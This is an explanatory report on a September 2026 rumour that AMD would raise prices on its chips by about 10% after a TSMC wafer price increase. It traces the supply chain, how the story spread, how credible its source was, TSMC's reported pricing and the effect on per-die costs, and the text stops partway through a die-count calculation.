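# AMD's reported 10% price rise after TSMC's wafer price increase (September 2026)

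## How does an AMD chip get from a TSMC wafer to a buyer, and who sets each price?

Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) is an American company that designs processors for PCs, game consoles, servers and AI data centres. Like Nvidia and Qualcomm, it is fabless, meaning that it designs and sells chips but pays a foundry to manufacture them. Its main foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest in the world. In September 2026, a Chinese supply-chain outlet reported that TSMC was raising its prices by about 10% and that AMD had told its customers to expect a similar increase. Both prices are set near the start of the supply chain. An AMD graphics chip usually passes through at least four companies before it reaches a shopper, and each company charges the next.

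### From wafer to working chip

A foundry makes chips on wafers, discs of silicon usually 300 mm across, and charges its customers by the wafer. Each wafer holds many copies of a design. A packaging firm then saws the wafer into separate pieces of silicon, called dies, and mounts them so that they can be plugged into a computer or soldered to a board. A product may contain one die or several. The size and efficiency of the circuits depend on the process node, meaning the generation of manufacturing technology. Nodes have names such as 4 nm or 2 nm (nanometres), and the industry calls the newest ones advanced and the older ones mature.

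Some dies on a wafer fail, and the share that work is called the yield. AMD's silicon cost per good die is the wafer price divided by the number of good dies. For example, a hypothetical $10,000 wafer with room for 100 dies would cost AMD about $125 per good die at an 80% yield and $111 at 90%. An improving yield can therefore offset part of a wafer price increase, and a low yield makes the increase per good die larger.

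AMD relies on TSMC for every wafer used in its processors and graphics chips at 7 nm or smaller, according to its filing for the quarter that ended on 27 June 2026 (AMD, 2026). For larger nodes, it relies mainly on another foundry, GlobalFoundries. AMD warns that moving a product to a different foundry could cause delays, lower yields or poorer performance, so it cannot quickly switch foundries in response to a TSMC price rise.

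AMD has no long-term commitment contracts with some of its manufacturing suppliers and buys many of their services by purchase order. Those suppliers are obliged to deliver only the quantities already on order, and they could "increase the prices that they charge us on short notice". The passage does not name TSMC as one of them. It describes one agreement with set prices, which is with GlobalFoundries and runs through 2026. These terms are consistent with a sudden TSMC increase but are not evidence of one. The same sentences appear in AMD's *Form 10-K* for 2025, so they are a standing warning to shareholders, not a sign of a dispute in the summer of 2026.

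At the end of June 2026, AMD had $30.3 billion in purchase commitments that it could cancel only at a significant penalty, with $17.4 billion due in the rest of the year. The total includes cloud computing and software licences as well as wafers, so the amount committed to wafers alone can't be worked out from it.

After the foundry makes the wafers, other firms package and test the chips and bill AMD separately. Two joint ventures between AMD and the Chinese company Tongfu Microelectronics do most of this work. AMD's inventory suggests that higher wafer prices in September would take some months to show up in its cost of sales. At the end of March 2026, according to AMD's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the company held $4.7 billion of unfinished goods, about as much as its entire cost of sales for the quarter ($4.6 billion), and another $2.5 billion of finished goods. This is a rough guide, since inventory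 also reflects what AMD expects to sell later.

### One graphics card, step by step

The Radeon RX 9070 XT is AMD's top gaming card of the current generation. It went on sale in March 2025 with 16 GB of memory and a recommended price of $599, according to The FPS Review's *AMD Comes Out Swinging with Both Fists*. TSMC charges AMD for the wafers that the card's GPU (graphics processing unit) is cut from.

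Other companies make the memory. DRAM is a computer's working memory, which holds data while a processor is using it. AMD's current graphics cards use a kind of DRAM called GDDR6. AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models in data centres, use HBM (high-bandwidth memory), which is made of stacked DRAM dies. Memory makers can shift production from one kind to another, and TrendForce's *AMD Reportedly Raises GPU-GDDR Kit Prices by ~10% for AIB Partners* (2026) relays a Chinese account of them moving capacity towards HBM and server memory, which leaves less for graphics cards.

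AMD sells the GPU and its memory together as a kit to board partners, companies such as Sapphire, ASUS and XFX that build and sell the finished cards. A partner that orders RX 9070 XT chips gets the GPU plus 16 GB of GDDR6, as Andreadis (2026) explains in *AMD reportedly raising prices on Radeon GPUs by 10% in July*. This helps small partners, which might struggle to get good terms on memory by themselves. PC Gamer's *AMD is reportedly bumping the price of its GPU and VRAM bundles* mentions a rumour from late 2025 that Nvidia would stop bundling memory with the GPUs it sells to its partners. Because a single price covers both parts, a partner whose kit goes up by 10% cannot tell from the invoice whether the silicon or the memory caused the increase.

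The partner then adds a circuit board, power components and a cooler, and sells the card to a distributor, a shop or a company that builds PCs. A 10% rise in the kit's price should raise the cost of a card by less than 10%, because the kit is only part of that cost. If the kit were half of it, the card would cost 5% more to make. TrendForce relays this reasoning. HotHardware's *AMD Finally Caves To Memory Shortage With GPU Price Hikes* leaned towards a larger rise in August 2026, citing a reported expectation at AMD that Radeon cards would return to their usual price position against Nvidia's. The RX 9070 XT then sold for $689 and its Nvidia rival for $950, which left plenty of room for an increase. The two accounts can both be right, because a 10% rise in the kit's price cannot by itself raise the retail price by more than 10%, but a seller whose competitors charge far more may well add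 to its own margin.

Shop prices also don't always change as soon as AMD's do. In December 2025, Tom's Hardware's *AMD raises Radeon RX 9000 GPU prices* (2025) cited an anonymous source in distribution who said AMD had added $10 to its kits for every 8 GB of memory. That came to $20 for an RX 9070 XT, or about 3% of the recommended price, but the cheapest one on sale still cost $599. Some shops were holding off on raising prices for the Christmas season, and others may have had cards in stock from before the change.

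AMD's contracts affect that delay. When AMD cuts a price, they usually require it to compensate distributors and board partners for the loss on stock they already hold. But the price rise reported for July 2026 applied only to new orders, according to Andreadis, so a partner with existing stock could keep selling it at the old price, or charge the new price and keep the difference. Retailers can also raise prices before the more expensive cards arrive, because they expect to pay more for the next delivery.

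AMD does not control the last price in the chain, the street price that shops charge. Burke, Clayton and colleagues (2025), in *We investigate whether AMD's 9070 series cards' release was a paper launch*, catalogued 51 listings of the RX 9070 XT at four American retailers around its launch. Only 12 were at the recommended price, and the average was $739, or 23% above it. Partners' versions with better coolers explain some of the gap, but Burke, Clayton and colleagues found smaller premiums on the older cards they checked. They partly blame AMD for not selling its own card, as Nvidia does, to undercut partners who raise their prices.

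AMD can lower a partner's costs after the fact. People in the trade told Burke and colleagues that it was doing so through direct price reductions, rebates and marketing funds. PC Gamer reported talk of launch rebates to retailers of $50, $60 or even $100 a card, but found it very hard to confirm them. The British shop eBuyer told a customer that it had received only a limited number of cards at the price AMD offered. AMD denied that $599 was a launch-only price.

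AMD's prices are hard to track because a partner may not end up paying the invoice price. At the end of March 2026, AMD owed $1.6 billion under marketing programmes of all kinds, across all its products. Cutting a rebate affects a partner in the same way as raising a price, but doesn't change the price list.

### Processors, chipsets and accelerators

A boxed Ryzen desktop processor takes a shorter route than a graphics card because the packaged chip is the finished product, with no board partner or memory involved. AMD sells it to a distributor, which sells it to a shop, and the shop sets the retail price with AMD's recommended price as a reference. A change in AMD's own price should therefore show more clearly in the retail price than it does with a graphics card, and a memory shortage is a poor explanation for that change.

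AMD sells laptop processors to PC makers, which solder them into machines, so the shopper sees a price for the laptop but not for the chip. These sales, too, are mostly by purchase order. AMD's customers supply forecasts but typically promise no minimum volume, and they can generally cancel orders for standard products more than 30 days before shipment for little or no fee. AMD has generally given them no long-term supply arrangement. Prices can therefore rise or fall from one order to the next, and a large PC maker has much more bargaining power than a small one.

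The price of the chipset, which links the processor on a motherboard to storage and other devices, is even less visible to buyers. AMD sells the chipset to motherboard manufacturers, who include its cost in the price of the board.

Instinct accelerators, AMD's chips for AI data centres, hardly have a standard price, because the largest buyers negotiate contracts that run for years. OpenAI signed one in October 2025 and Meta another in February 2026, each planning to install up to 6 gigawatts of AMD chips (the trade measures such orders by the electricity the chips will draw). Each contract gave the buyer a warrant, a right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each as purchases and AMD's share price reach set targets. AMD had about 1.63 billion shares outstanding in June 2026, so each warrant could cover almost a tenth of that number. None of these shares had vested by then. The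 warrants are in effect a discount whose size depends on AMD's share price, so a flat 10% rise is hard to apply to these contracts.

These routes differ greatly in size. Graphics cards, whose prices the public watches most closely, are a small part of what AMD sells. In the first quarter of 2026, AMD's gaming business, which includes console chips as well as graphics cards, brought in $720 million, or 7% of revenue. PC processors and their chipsets brought in 28%, and data-centre products 56%. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reported that the data-centre share had reached 64%, or $8.5 billion, by the third quarter.

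### Which of these prices anyone can see

| Price | Who charges whom | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer | TSMC charges AMD | No |
| GPU-and-memory kit | AMD charges the board partner | No |
| Finished card, wholesale | The board partner charges a distributor or shop | No |
| Laptop processor, chipset | AMD charges the PC or motherboard maker | No |
| Instinct accelerator | AMD charges a large buyer under contract | No, though AMD discloses the size of some deals and the warrants |
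| Recommended price | AMD suggests it; no shop has to follow it | Yes |
| Street price | The shop charges the buyer | Yes |

AMD publishes recommended prices in its launch announcements. For the cheaper RX 9060 XT, AMD (2025) gave $299 with 8 GB of memory and $349 with 16 GB. Street prices are also public. Prices further up the chain are confidential between the two companies involved, and they get out when someone who has received a price notice talks. Tom's Hardware's unnamed distributor revealed the kit increase of December 2025. ChannelGate, a Chinese supply-chain outlet that English-language coverage also calls Board Channels, posted the increase for August 2026 on the social network Weibo, according to The Next Web's *AMD is raising Radeon GPU prices by at least 10 percent*.

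AMD's notices to its board partners go to around ten companies, and their distributors soon hear of them, so it is not surprising that such notices leak. Board partners can know at first hand what AMD intends to charge. They don't buy the wafers for these cards from TSMC or see the invoices, so they know what TSMC charges AMD only from what AMD or somebody else tells them. The September report made a claim about both prices.

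## What did the September 2026 report say, and how good was its source?

The earliest dated version in the coverage is an English summary that harukaze5719, a Korean hardware enthusiast who relays supply-chain reports, posted on the social network X on 17 September 2026. The post's ID number corresponds to about 05:33 UTC, early afternoon in China. PC Format's *AMD zapowiada 10-procentowe podwyżki cen swoich układów* (2026) reproduces the post in full. Citing ChannelGate, harukaze5719 wrote that AMD would raise prices for AI accelerators, consumer graphics chips and motherboard chipsets by about 10% in the fourth quarter because of TSMC's own increase. ChannelGate had not mentioned CPUs, the main processors that AMD sells to PC users under the name Ryzen, but harukaze5719 thought readers "should consider also include" them.

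A fuller account in Chinese followed a day later. 中华网's *AMD全系列芯片涨价10%！显卡、主板、CPU都跑不掉* (2026) reprinted it from the technology news site Kuai Keji (快科技). It attributes these claims to ChannelGate:

- TSMC had notified customers that its quotes for making chips would go up by about 10%, because its manufacturing costs kept rising.
- AMD had sent notices to several customers. It planned to raise its own quotes by a similar 10% or so, uniformly, across its full range of chips.
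- The change might take effect within the fourth quarter. It was not limited to AI accelerators and consumer graphics chips but also took in "motherboard chipsets and other products".
- Board makers were already preparing their response and would most likely raise retail prices too.

Kuai Keji attributes AMD's notice to inside information from "upstream" manufacturers, which could mean AMD itself or a company that buys from it. It cites only ChannelGate for TSMC's notice. It doesn't specify which process nodes TSMC was repricing or which models AMD was, and it gives no amount in dollars or yuan and no starting date more exact than a three-month window.

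### How the story spread

English-language hardware sites picked the story up within hours. By 12:39 UTC the same day, the Chinese games site 3DM had published *AMD计划全线涨价10% 含GPU、CPU甚至主板芯片组* (2026), a translation of an article from one of those sites, TechPowerUp. Another, Wccftech, became the main source for outlets elsewhere. The Russian site iXBT cited it that afternoon, and PC Format in Poland did so the next day. TechRadar's *AMD GPUs and CPUs could be the next victims* traces the story from Wccftech to harukaze5719, who had pointed to a post by ChannelGate. All of these articles rely on that one post, so together they are no stronger evidence than the post alone.

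The reports varied in certainty, and some contained errors. harukaze5719 wrote that AMD "will" raise prices, whereas Kuai Keji reported only that the change "might take effect" in the fourth quarter. PC Format added that TSMC's notice was official, and its headline said AMD had announced the increase, although AMD had announced nothing. TechRadar warned that AMD's motherboards could cost more, but AMD sells the chipset and other companies make the board. *Процессоры Ryzen могут подорожать на 10%* (Dexter, 2026) mistakenly described the chipsets as "CPUs for motherboards", a product that doesn't exist.

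Some writers added their own explanations. In *台积电代工涨价传导*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 李 described AMD's decision as a "full pass-through" of TSMC's increase, meaning that AMD added all of its extra wafer cost to its own prices, and inferred that AMD thought its customers could bear it. 李 treats the matching percentages as proof that AMD was passing on exactly what TSMC had added. But the wafer accounts for only part of a chip's price, so if both 10% figures are right, AMD was asking for more than the extra amount it pays for wafers.

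### Were Ryzen processors included?

Outlets disagreed most about processors. TechRadar quoted ChannelGate as describing a "price adjustment" across AMD's "entire chip product line", and took that to mean all products, including CPUs. Schilling similarly used "across all product groups" in the headline of the German article *Über alle Produktgruppen hinweg*. But 李 wrote that the increase explicitly covered three product groups, and that Ryzen was not among them but was at risk because TSMC also makes those chips.

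Both readings have some basis in the Chinese text, which combines a broad phrase (the full range of chips) with a list of examples that leaves out Ryzen, AMD's best-known product. The list ends in "and other products", so it doesn't exclude anything. 李 treated the list as complete, while TechRadar took the broad phrase literally and didn't address the odd omission of Ryzen.

| Account | Published (UTC) | Products listed | Ryzen |
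|---|---|---|---|
| harukaze5719, on X | 17 September, 05:33 | AI accelerators, graphics chips, chipsets | Not mentioned by ChannelGate, but worth assuming |
| 3DM, from TechPowerUp | 17 September, 12:39 | Graphics chips, chipsets | In the headline; "may" be affected in the text |
| Dexter, from Wccftech | 17 September, 14:39 | AI accelerators, graphics cards, "CPUs for motherboards" | In the headline; unconfirmed in the text |
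| 中华网, from Kuai Keji | 18 September, 06:51 | Full range, with three groups as examples | In the headline; not directly mentioned in the notice |
| TechRadar, from Wccftech | 18 September | Entire chip line | Included |
| 李 | 18 September, 17:21 | AI accelerators, graphics chips, chipsets | Not listed, but at risk |

Three of the six put processors in the headline and then qualified the claim in the text, so someone who read only the headlines would have thought a Ryzen increase was much better established than it was. In the Ukrainian edition of the technology site Gagadget, Кратюк, in *Інсайдер*, cited an article in The Verge and reported without qualification that AMD's processors would cost 10% more. In the site's English edition, the web address describes Ryzen as getting "a pass". The two editions thus drew opposite conclusions from the same lack of information about processor prices.

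News from Intel, AMD's main rival in processors, probably encouraged the broader reading. According to 李, Intel had recently announced that it would raise PC processor prices by about 10% on 5 October. That made a matching increase at AMD an obvious second story, though AMD had not announced such an increase.

The coverage also contained a smaller slip about the omission of Ryzen. Kuai Keji said AMD's notice had left it out, while harukaze5719 said ChannelGate's report had. An omission from AMD's notice would be evidence about AMD's plans, but an omission from ChannelGate's report might only reflect what its informants happened to pass on. The quoted phrases that circulated come from ChannelGate's post, not from AMD's letter to its customers.

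### Wafers or memory?

TechRadar's article traces the increase to TSMC, which does not make the memory on graphics cards, but its headline presented the increase as the latest result of the "RAM crisis", the shortage of memory chips that had been pushing up the price of PC parts. The shortage could explain higher prices for GPU-and-memory kits, but hardly for chipsets, which AMD sells without memory.

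At the end of October, 吕 (2026), in *AMD或在11月再次涨价 提高GPU+GDDR6显存供货价格*, attributed AMD's August price increase on Radeon cards to TSMC's higher quotes. When that increase was first reported, more than a month before ChannelGate's post about wafers, The Next Web had attributed it to memory costs. The October article combined two separate reports, each with a figure of about 10%. Readers who follow AMD's prices through news summaries could easily count the same increase twice or attribute it to the wrong supplier.

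### What ChannelGate can and cannot see

ChannelGate's Chinese name is 视博合聚. IT之家's *消息称 AMD 拟计划本月再调涨 GPU + D6 显存套料供货成本* (2026) identifies it as part of 博板堂 / 视讯堂, the group known in English as Board Channels. HardverFokusz's *Drágulhatnak az AMD chipek a TSMC miatt* (2026) describes it as a platform that brings together retailers and supply-chain companies. ChannelGate's August report appeared on Weibo, but Кратюк says the September one appeared on WeChat, another Chinese platform. ChannelGate doesn't name its informants, but its subject matter suggests they work at board partners, distributors and shops.

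Such people do receive these documents. When AMD raised its kit prices in July, it sent formal notices to Sapphire, ASUS, XFX, Vastarmor (瀚铠) and others, according to 3DM's *下半年涨价率先启动 AMD显卡宣布涨价约10%* (2026). *RX 9000系列Q3全面涨价 涨幅比首发最高50%* (吕, 2026) reports that Board Channels published AMD's third-quarter guide prices for Radeon cards in China in August. AMD expected its partners to follow those prices. A price schedule for named models is hard to guess and easy to check, so the leak suggests that Board Channels has access to the graphics-card trade.

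That access makes some of the September report's claims more credible than others. The claim about graphics chips is the best supported, since board partners buy those directly. The claim about chipsets is also fairly credible. ASUS and some other card makers build motherboards too, and 3DM notes that AMD seldom changes chipset prices, so a notice about them would have stood out. The claim about accelerators is weaker, because a graphics-card maker or a distributor in China has no obvious way of knowing the terms of AMD's contracts with large AI companies. At most, AMD's notice may have mentioned accelerators when describing the scope of the increase.

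Ryzen falls somewhere in between. Distributors handle boxed processors, so at least some of ChannelGate's likely informants should have heard about any Ryzen price increase. Their silence is weak evidence against one, though there would have been little reason to mention processors in a notice to motherboard and graphics-card makers.

ChannelGate's information about TSMC is second-hand at best. Its informants may have learned of TSMC's increase from AMD's own notice, in which case they know what reason AMD gave its customers but not what TSMC charged AMD. A company raising its prices has an interest in blaming a supplier. The informants may also have read about the increase, because the press had been discussing TSMC's prices for months. In June, *TSMC is reportedly hiking prices for 'all advanced nodes'* (Uko, 2026) covered a reported rise of 5–10%. ChannelGate's figure is at the top of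 that range, which makes it plausible but doesn't independently confirm it.

Board Channels had carried a very similar story when the RX 6000 series was AMD's current generation of graphics cards. The FPS Review's *AMD Increasing Pricing of Radeon RX 6000 Series Graphics Cards* relayed a post from the Board Channels forums saying that AMD had notified board partners of a rise of about 10%. Like the September 2026 post, the earlier one cited "upstream sources" and gave TSMC's costs as the reason. But it named one product line and put the rise at $20 to $40 a card, and a partner could have checked both details against the next invoice. The September 2026 post covered far more products and gave far fewer details that could be checked.

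ChannelGate's sources also have an interest in what it reports. A distributor with a large stock of graphics cards benefits when shops expect prices to rise, because they order sooner and haggle less. This may help explain why news of increases reaches ChannelGate so readily, though it is no reason to think anyone invented the notice.

### The response from AMD, TSMC and investors

AMD had not confirmed the report when 李 wrote about it on 18 September, and HardverFokusz and 3DM also described it as unofficial. The September coverage included no statement from TSMC. The lack of comment is little evidence for or against the report, because the prices both companies charge their customers are confidential.

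AMD's shares barely moved. According to 李, they rose by almost 2% before the New York market opened on Friday 18 September and were up by more than 1.4% early in the session, then slipped slightly below the previous close. 李's article appeared at 01:21 on Saturday in China, early afternoon on Friday in New York, so it does not include the closing price. Investors could have reacted on Thursday, because the X post went up about eight hours before trading began that day and the hardware sites covered it the same day. A swing of one or two per cent is ordinary for AMD's shares, and there is no evidence that the report caused this one.

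Any investor reaction to the report would be hard to interpret. Higher prices would help AMD's profits if customers kept buying, but a higher bill from TSMC would hurt them. The report described both increases, and investors may also have discounted it as a rumour.

### What a notice to partners would establish

If ChannelGate was right, AMD told some of its customers in or shortly before mid-September that it meant to charge them about 10% more, probably from some point in the fourth quarter. That does not establish that AMD went on to charge the higher price, or that every customer paid it. Planned increases can be delayed. HotHardware reported that AMD had been planning its August increase since June but held off because sellers still had stock to clear, shoppers were sensitive to price and Nvidia had not yet raised its own prices again. The September report describes a later stage, since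 the notices had supposedly gone out, but the same reasons for delay could still apply.

The report establishes even less about what shoppers would pay. Kuai Keji's line about board makers raising retail prices is a forecast, not part of AMD's notice. A 10% increase on the kit would add less than 10% to the cost of a finished graphics card, which has other parts, and the effect on a motherboard should be smaller still, because the chipset is one component among many. ChannelGate did not name boxed Ryzen processors, which reach shoppers most directly.

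## What had TSMC told its customers?

By the time ChannelGate's post appeared in September, reporters had been covering TSMC's price talks for more than three months. Most accounts put the increase at 5–10%, and the best-sourced gave January 2027 as the starting date. AMD's increase would supposedly come in the fourth quarter of 2026, before TSMC's new prices took effect and well before AMD could sell any chips made at those prices.

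### The reports of June and July

As early as 2025, Tom's Hardware reported in *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes* that TSMC planned to raise wafer prices by up to 10% the following year. Mishra wrote in *TSMC to Raise Advanced Chip Prices 3%-10% From 2026* that the increase would start on 1 January 2026 and that TSMC had told customers to expect further annual increases through 2029.

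A new round of reports began on 1 June 2026. According to SemiMedia's *TSMC may raise 3nm prices* (2026), TSMC was considering raising 3 nm prices by up to 15% in the second half of the year, and perhaps by another 5–10% in 2027. On 4 June, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, told shareholders that he "would like to" raise prices. The chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, told the BBC the same day that he did not rule out an increase.

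The journalist Tim Culpan then reported that the increase was much broader than 3 nm. His newsletter article of 23 June, *TSMC Clients Handed Price Hikes Across All Advanced Nodes* (Culpan, 2026), cited several sources who said TSMC had told clients to expect higher prices at 7 nm and every newer node, which together brought in about three-quarters of its wafer revenue. Culpan heard conflicting figures, mostly between 5% and 10%, and suspected that the rise differed by client, node and type of product. Some clients were already paying more, and TSMC had told the others to allow for the higher cost in their purchase orders.

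An increase this broad would cover every AMD processor and graphics chip made at 7 nm or smaller. Uko named AMD among the customers facing higher costs.

In mid-July, Taiwanese media reported that several chip designers had also received notices of higher mature-node prices from January 2027, according to TechNode's *TSMC to raise mature-node foundry prices starting January 2027* (2026). This matters less to AMD, which gets most of its larger-node wafers from GlobalFoundries.

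The most detailed account came from the Japanese business publication Nikkei Asia on 21 July. Kalia and Shah (2026) summarised it for Reuters the same day. Citing multiple sources, Nikkei reported that TSMC would raise prices by up to 10% on both advanced and mature nodes from the start of 2027, and that talks with customers had begun in June and ended in July. TSMC would neither confirm nor deny the report, according to TaiwanPlus' *TSMC Declines To Confirm Report of 2027 Price Hikes* (2026).

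Reuters may have confirmed the story separately. Evertiq's *Reuters* (2026), a Swedish trade article, attributes the same dates and percentages to two people with knowledge of the talks who spoke to Reuters. But it links to a Reuters story whose web address still credits Nikkei Asia. News agencies often update such a story once their own reporters have confirmed it, which would explain the link, but Evertiq may instead have misread which outlet the two people had spoken to.

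Nikkei reportedly named Nvidia, Apple, Arm and MediaTek among the affected customers but not AMD, though its list was only a set of examples. The graphics analyst Jon Peddie writes in *AI demand pushes hardware prices higher* (2026) that TSMC finished negotiating with Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Qualcomm in July, and he calls the date of 1 January 2027 firm. He doesn't give a source for AMD's part in the talks.

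### A base rise and a surcharge

Nikkei described a base rise of 5–10%, depending on the customer and product, and a surcharge on some high-performance computing (HPC) wafers. HPC is TSMC's broad category for chips such as processors and AI accelerators, and it made up 66% of the company's revenue in the second quarter. A customer that orders more HPC wafers than it originally committed to would pay a further 10–15% on the extra ones, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Plans Up to 10% Price Hikes in 2027* (2026). Prices on mature nodes would also rise by up to 10%, with smaller increases for some products.

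The 25% in the headline of Shilov (2026), *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services*, is the sum of the two maximums. Few customers would see their whole bill rise by that much. Suppose a customer commits to 10,000 wafers at $10,000 each but orders 12,000. With a base rise of 10%, the committed wafers cost $11,000 each. The extra 2,000 also carry a surcharge of 15% of the old price, so they cost $12,500 each. The total is $135 million, which is 12.5% more than the $120 million the customer would have paid at the old prices.

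Peddie expects AMD to end up near the base rise because it orders closer to plan than Nvidia, which habitually orders more than it forecast. This is Peddie's judgement of AMD's habits, and AMD has not commented. AMD's data-centre revenue nearly doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so it could easily need more wafers than it had committed to. J.P. Morgan's analysts, cited by TrendForce, expected prices for advanced nodes to rise by 8–10% in 2027.

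The pricing in these accounts is more complicated than ChannelGate's flat 10%. TSMC had no single increase for AMD to copy. If AMD's wafer prices rose by 10%, AMD negotiated that figure with TSMC, and it could as easily have been 6%.

### Why TSMC wanted more

Nikkei's sources attributed the price increase to more expensive materials, manufacturing equipment and overseas factory construction. TSMC's results call of 16 July supports much of this. In the transcript, *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei gives rising tool prices as the second reason, after demand, for raising the year's investment budget from the $52–56 billion announced in January to $60–64 billion. Huang expected new overseas factories to take 2–3 percentage points off TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the goods, and 3–4 points in later years.

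These costs had not yet hurt TSMC much. Its gross margin was 67.7% in the second quarter, 1.5 percentage points higher than in the first. It could charge more mainly because its customers wanted more chips than it could make and had no ready alternative. Wei called the gap between demand and supply "very big", and Uko reported that the Arizona factories had sold all their capacity through 2027. A chip designer that wants to use another foundry has to adapt its designs, run test chips and wait for capacity, a process Wei said takes about five years.

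Culpan's sources also said that senior managers had been telling sales staff since early 2026 to find ways to charge more, because TSMC had watched the memory makers raise their prices and wanted to do the same. Wei came close to saying this on the July call when he joked that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin. But he promised that TSMC would not suddenly charge four or five times as much, because its customers could not survive that.

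In both June and July, TSMC's official answer was that it does not comment on pricing and that its pricing strategy is "strategic, not opportunistic". Culpan took this as a tacit admission, but Wei revealed more when he told shareholders that he would like to raise prices.

The case for raising prices on mature nodes was weaker, and an increase there looks more like a use of bargaining power than a response to shortage. Liu Pei-chen of the Taiwan Institute of Economic Research told reporters that TSMC was moving capacity to advanced nodes and leaving the older ones short. But a day after TechNode reported this, Wei said that the only scarce chips on mature nodes were those linked to AI, such as power management chips, and that TSMC was adding mature capacity in its more valuable lines.

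### Higher figures in the autumn

The reported price increases grew after September. On 5 October, 金融界's *再涨价！消息称台积电先进晶圆价格2027Q1拟计划再上调6%~8%* (2026) carried a summary of an article from the Korean outlet ddaily. The article claimed that TSMC planned to raise the price of its most advanced wafers by another 6–8% in the first quarter of 2027, on top of the 10–20% it had already decided on, and gave manufacturing and electricity costs as the reasons. Together, the two increases would compound to 17–30%. The claim is third-hand, and its starting figure of 10–20% is twice Nikkei's base rise.

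TSMC's next results call, on 15 October, followed more talk of steep increases on both kinds of node. Wei said TSMC prices wafers flexibly, depending on where it makes them and with what technology (三立新聞網, *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價*, 2026). He did not confirm a percentage. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that supply-chain sources nonetheless heard TSMC asserting its bargaining power more openly than before.

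By 20 November, Taiwanese chip designers had started to receive notices of price increases for the new year. TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) put the increases at 10% to more than 20%, a range that covers TSMC and other foundries together. It also relayed a Chinese report that TSMC now sets a credit limit for each customer and wants cash for any part of an order above it.

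| Report | Nodes | Size of increase | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiMedia, 1 June | 3 nm | Up to 15%, then perhaps 5–10% | Second half of 2026, then 2027 |
| Culpan, 23 June | 7 nm and newer | Mostly 5–10% | Already under way for some clients |
| TechNode, 15 July | Mature | Varies by customer | January 2027 |
| Kalia and Shah, from Nikkei Asia, 21 July | Advanced and mature | Up to 10% | Start of 2027 |
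| ChannelGate, 17 September | Not specified | About 10% | Not given |
| 金融界, from ddaily, 5 October | Most advanced | 6–8% on top of 10–20% | First quarter of 2027 |
| TechSpot, 20 November | Foundries in general | 10% to over 20% | First quarter of 2027 |

### Why would AMD raise its prices first?

TechSpot's November article predicted that the first-quarter increases would affect Taiwanese designers' shipments around March or April. The effect on AMD would probably come later, because at the end of March 2026 it held inventory equal to nearly five months of its cost of sales. If AMD still holds inventory for that long, wafers bought at January's prices will enter its costs around the end of May 2027. Peddie expects shoppers to notice the effect in the middle of 2027 or later, because products already in the pipeline use wafers bought under the old contracts.

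An AMD price increase between October and December 2026 would therefore come five to eight months before the higher cost it was said to pass on.

AMD may simply have acted early. If Peddie is right about the talks, it had known its new wafer prices since July, and a company that expects to pay more to replace its stock has a reason to charge more for what it already holds. The other chip designers in TechSpot's article were also trying to get ahead of the increase by settling new prices with their customers before April, but they wanted those prices to take effect when the new costs did. AMD sells mostly by purchase order and could have waited until spring too. By raising prices in the fourth quarter, it would be selling chips made from cheaper wafers at the higher price. That makes commercial sense when chips are scarce, but until AMD's costs caught up, the whole difference would be extra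 profit rather than a pass-through of higher costs.

The timing would be less odd if TSMC had already raised AMD's prices during 2026. Culpan reported that TSMC had done so for some clients, and expected the increases to take effect in the second half of the year. If AMD's wafer prices rose in July, the same estimate of its stock suggests that its costs would rise around the end of November, within the quarter ChannelGate named. TechNode also implied in July that TSMC had already raised prices on advanced nodes such as 3 nm.

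Other accounts suggest otherwise. According to TrendForce, Nikkei reported that TSMC planned to delay the increases until 2027 to give customers time to prepare. TechSpot wrote in July, in *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes* (2026), that TSMC had kept its prices relatively steady until then. Culpan and Nikkei may have been describing the same increase, since the percentages and the advanced nodes match and the talks Nikkei reported began in the month of Culpan's article. In that case, TSMC either moved the starting date or agreed on different dates with different customers, and no public source shows which date AMD got.

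TSMC's accounts can't settle the question either. Huang expected the start of 2 nm production to lower the third-quarter gross margin by 3–4 points. The margin fell by 1.3 points, to 66.4%, according to Wallstreetcn's report on the October call, so other factors offset about two or three points. A 5% rise on all advanced wafers would have added roughly one point. The results are therefore consistent with a price increase, but in July Huang had attributed the offset he expected to strong demand and better productivity, and those could account for all of it.

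Wafer prices may also have been only one of several reasons for AMD's increase. TaiwanPlus and Peddie both mention that AMD had already raised some prices earlier in 2026, so it did not need a TSMC increase to do so. Memory had become more expensive, and packaging was scarce. Wei said in July that TSMC's own packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth. Scarcity and Intel's announced price rise, unlike memory costs, could also help explain higher chipset prices.

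This last explanation has the most support because it explains both the size and the date of AMD's increase. A 10% rise in wafer prices alone would not have required AMD to charge 10% more. Some repricing ahead of January probably contributed too. A separate 2026 wafer increase is plausible, but the evidence that AMD was paying one comes largely from Culpan's unnamed sources, who were speaking about TSMC's clients in general.

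## How much does a 10% dearer wafer add to the cost of a chip?

A 10% rise in TSMC's wafer price would add about $15–18 to AMD's cost for each working RX 9070 XT chip, and a little over $4 for an eight-core Ryzen desktop processor. Neither company publishes wafer prices or yields, so both figures depend on outside estimates. If a wafer costs 10% more and the yield stays the same, every working die cut from it also costs 10% more. The estimates are needed to convert that percentage into dollars and to work out how much of a product's total cost is silicon.

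### How many dies fit on a wafer?

Wafers are round and dies are rectangular, so the dies at the edge are incomplete and AMD can't sell them. A common approximation for the number of whole dies is:

N = π(d/2)²/S − πd/√(2S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and S is the area of one die. The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's area. The second term subtracts the incomplete dies, whose number is roughly the wafer's circumference divided by the diagonal of a square die.

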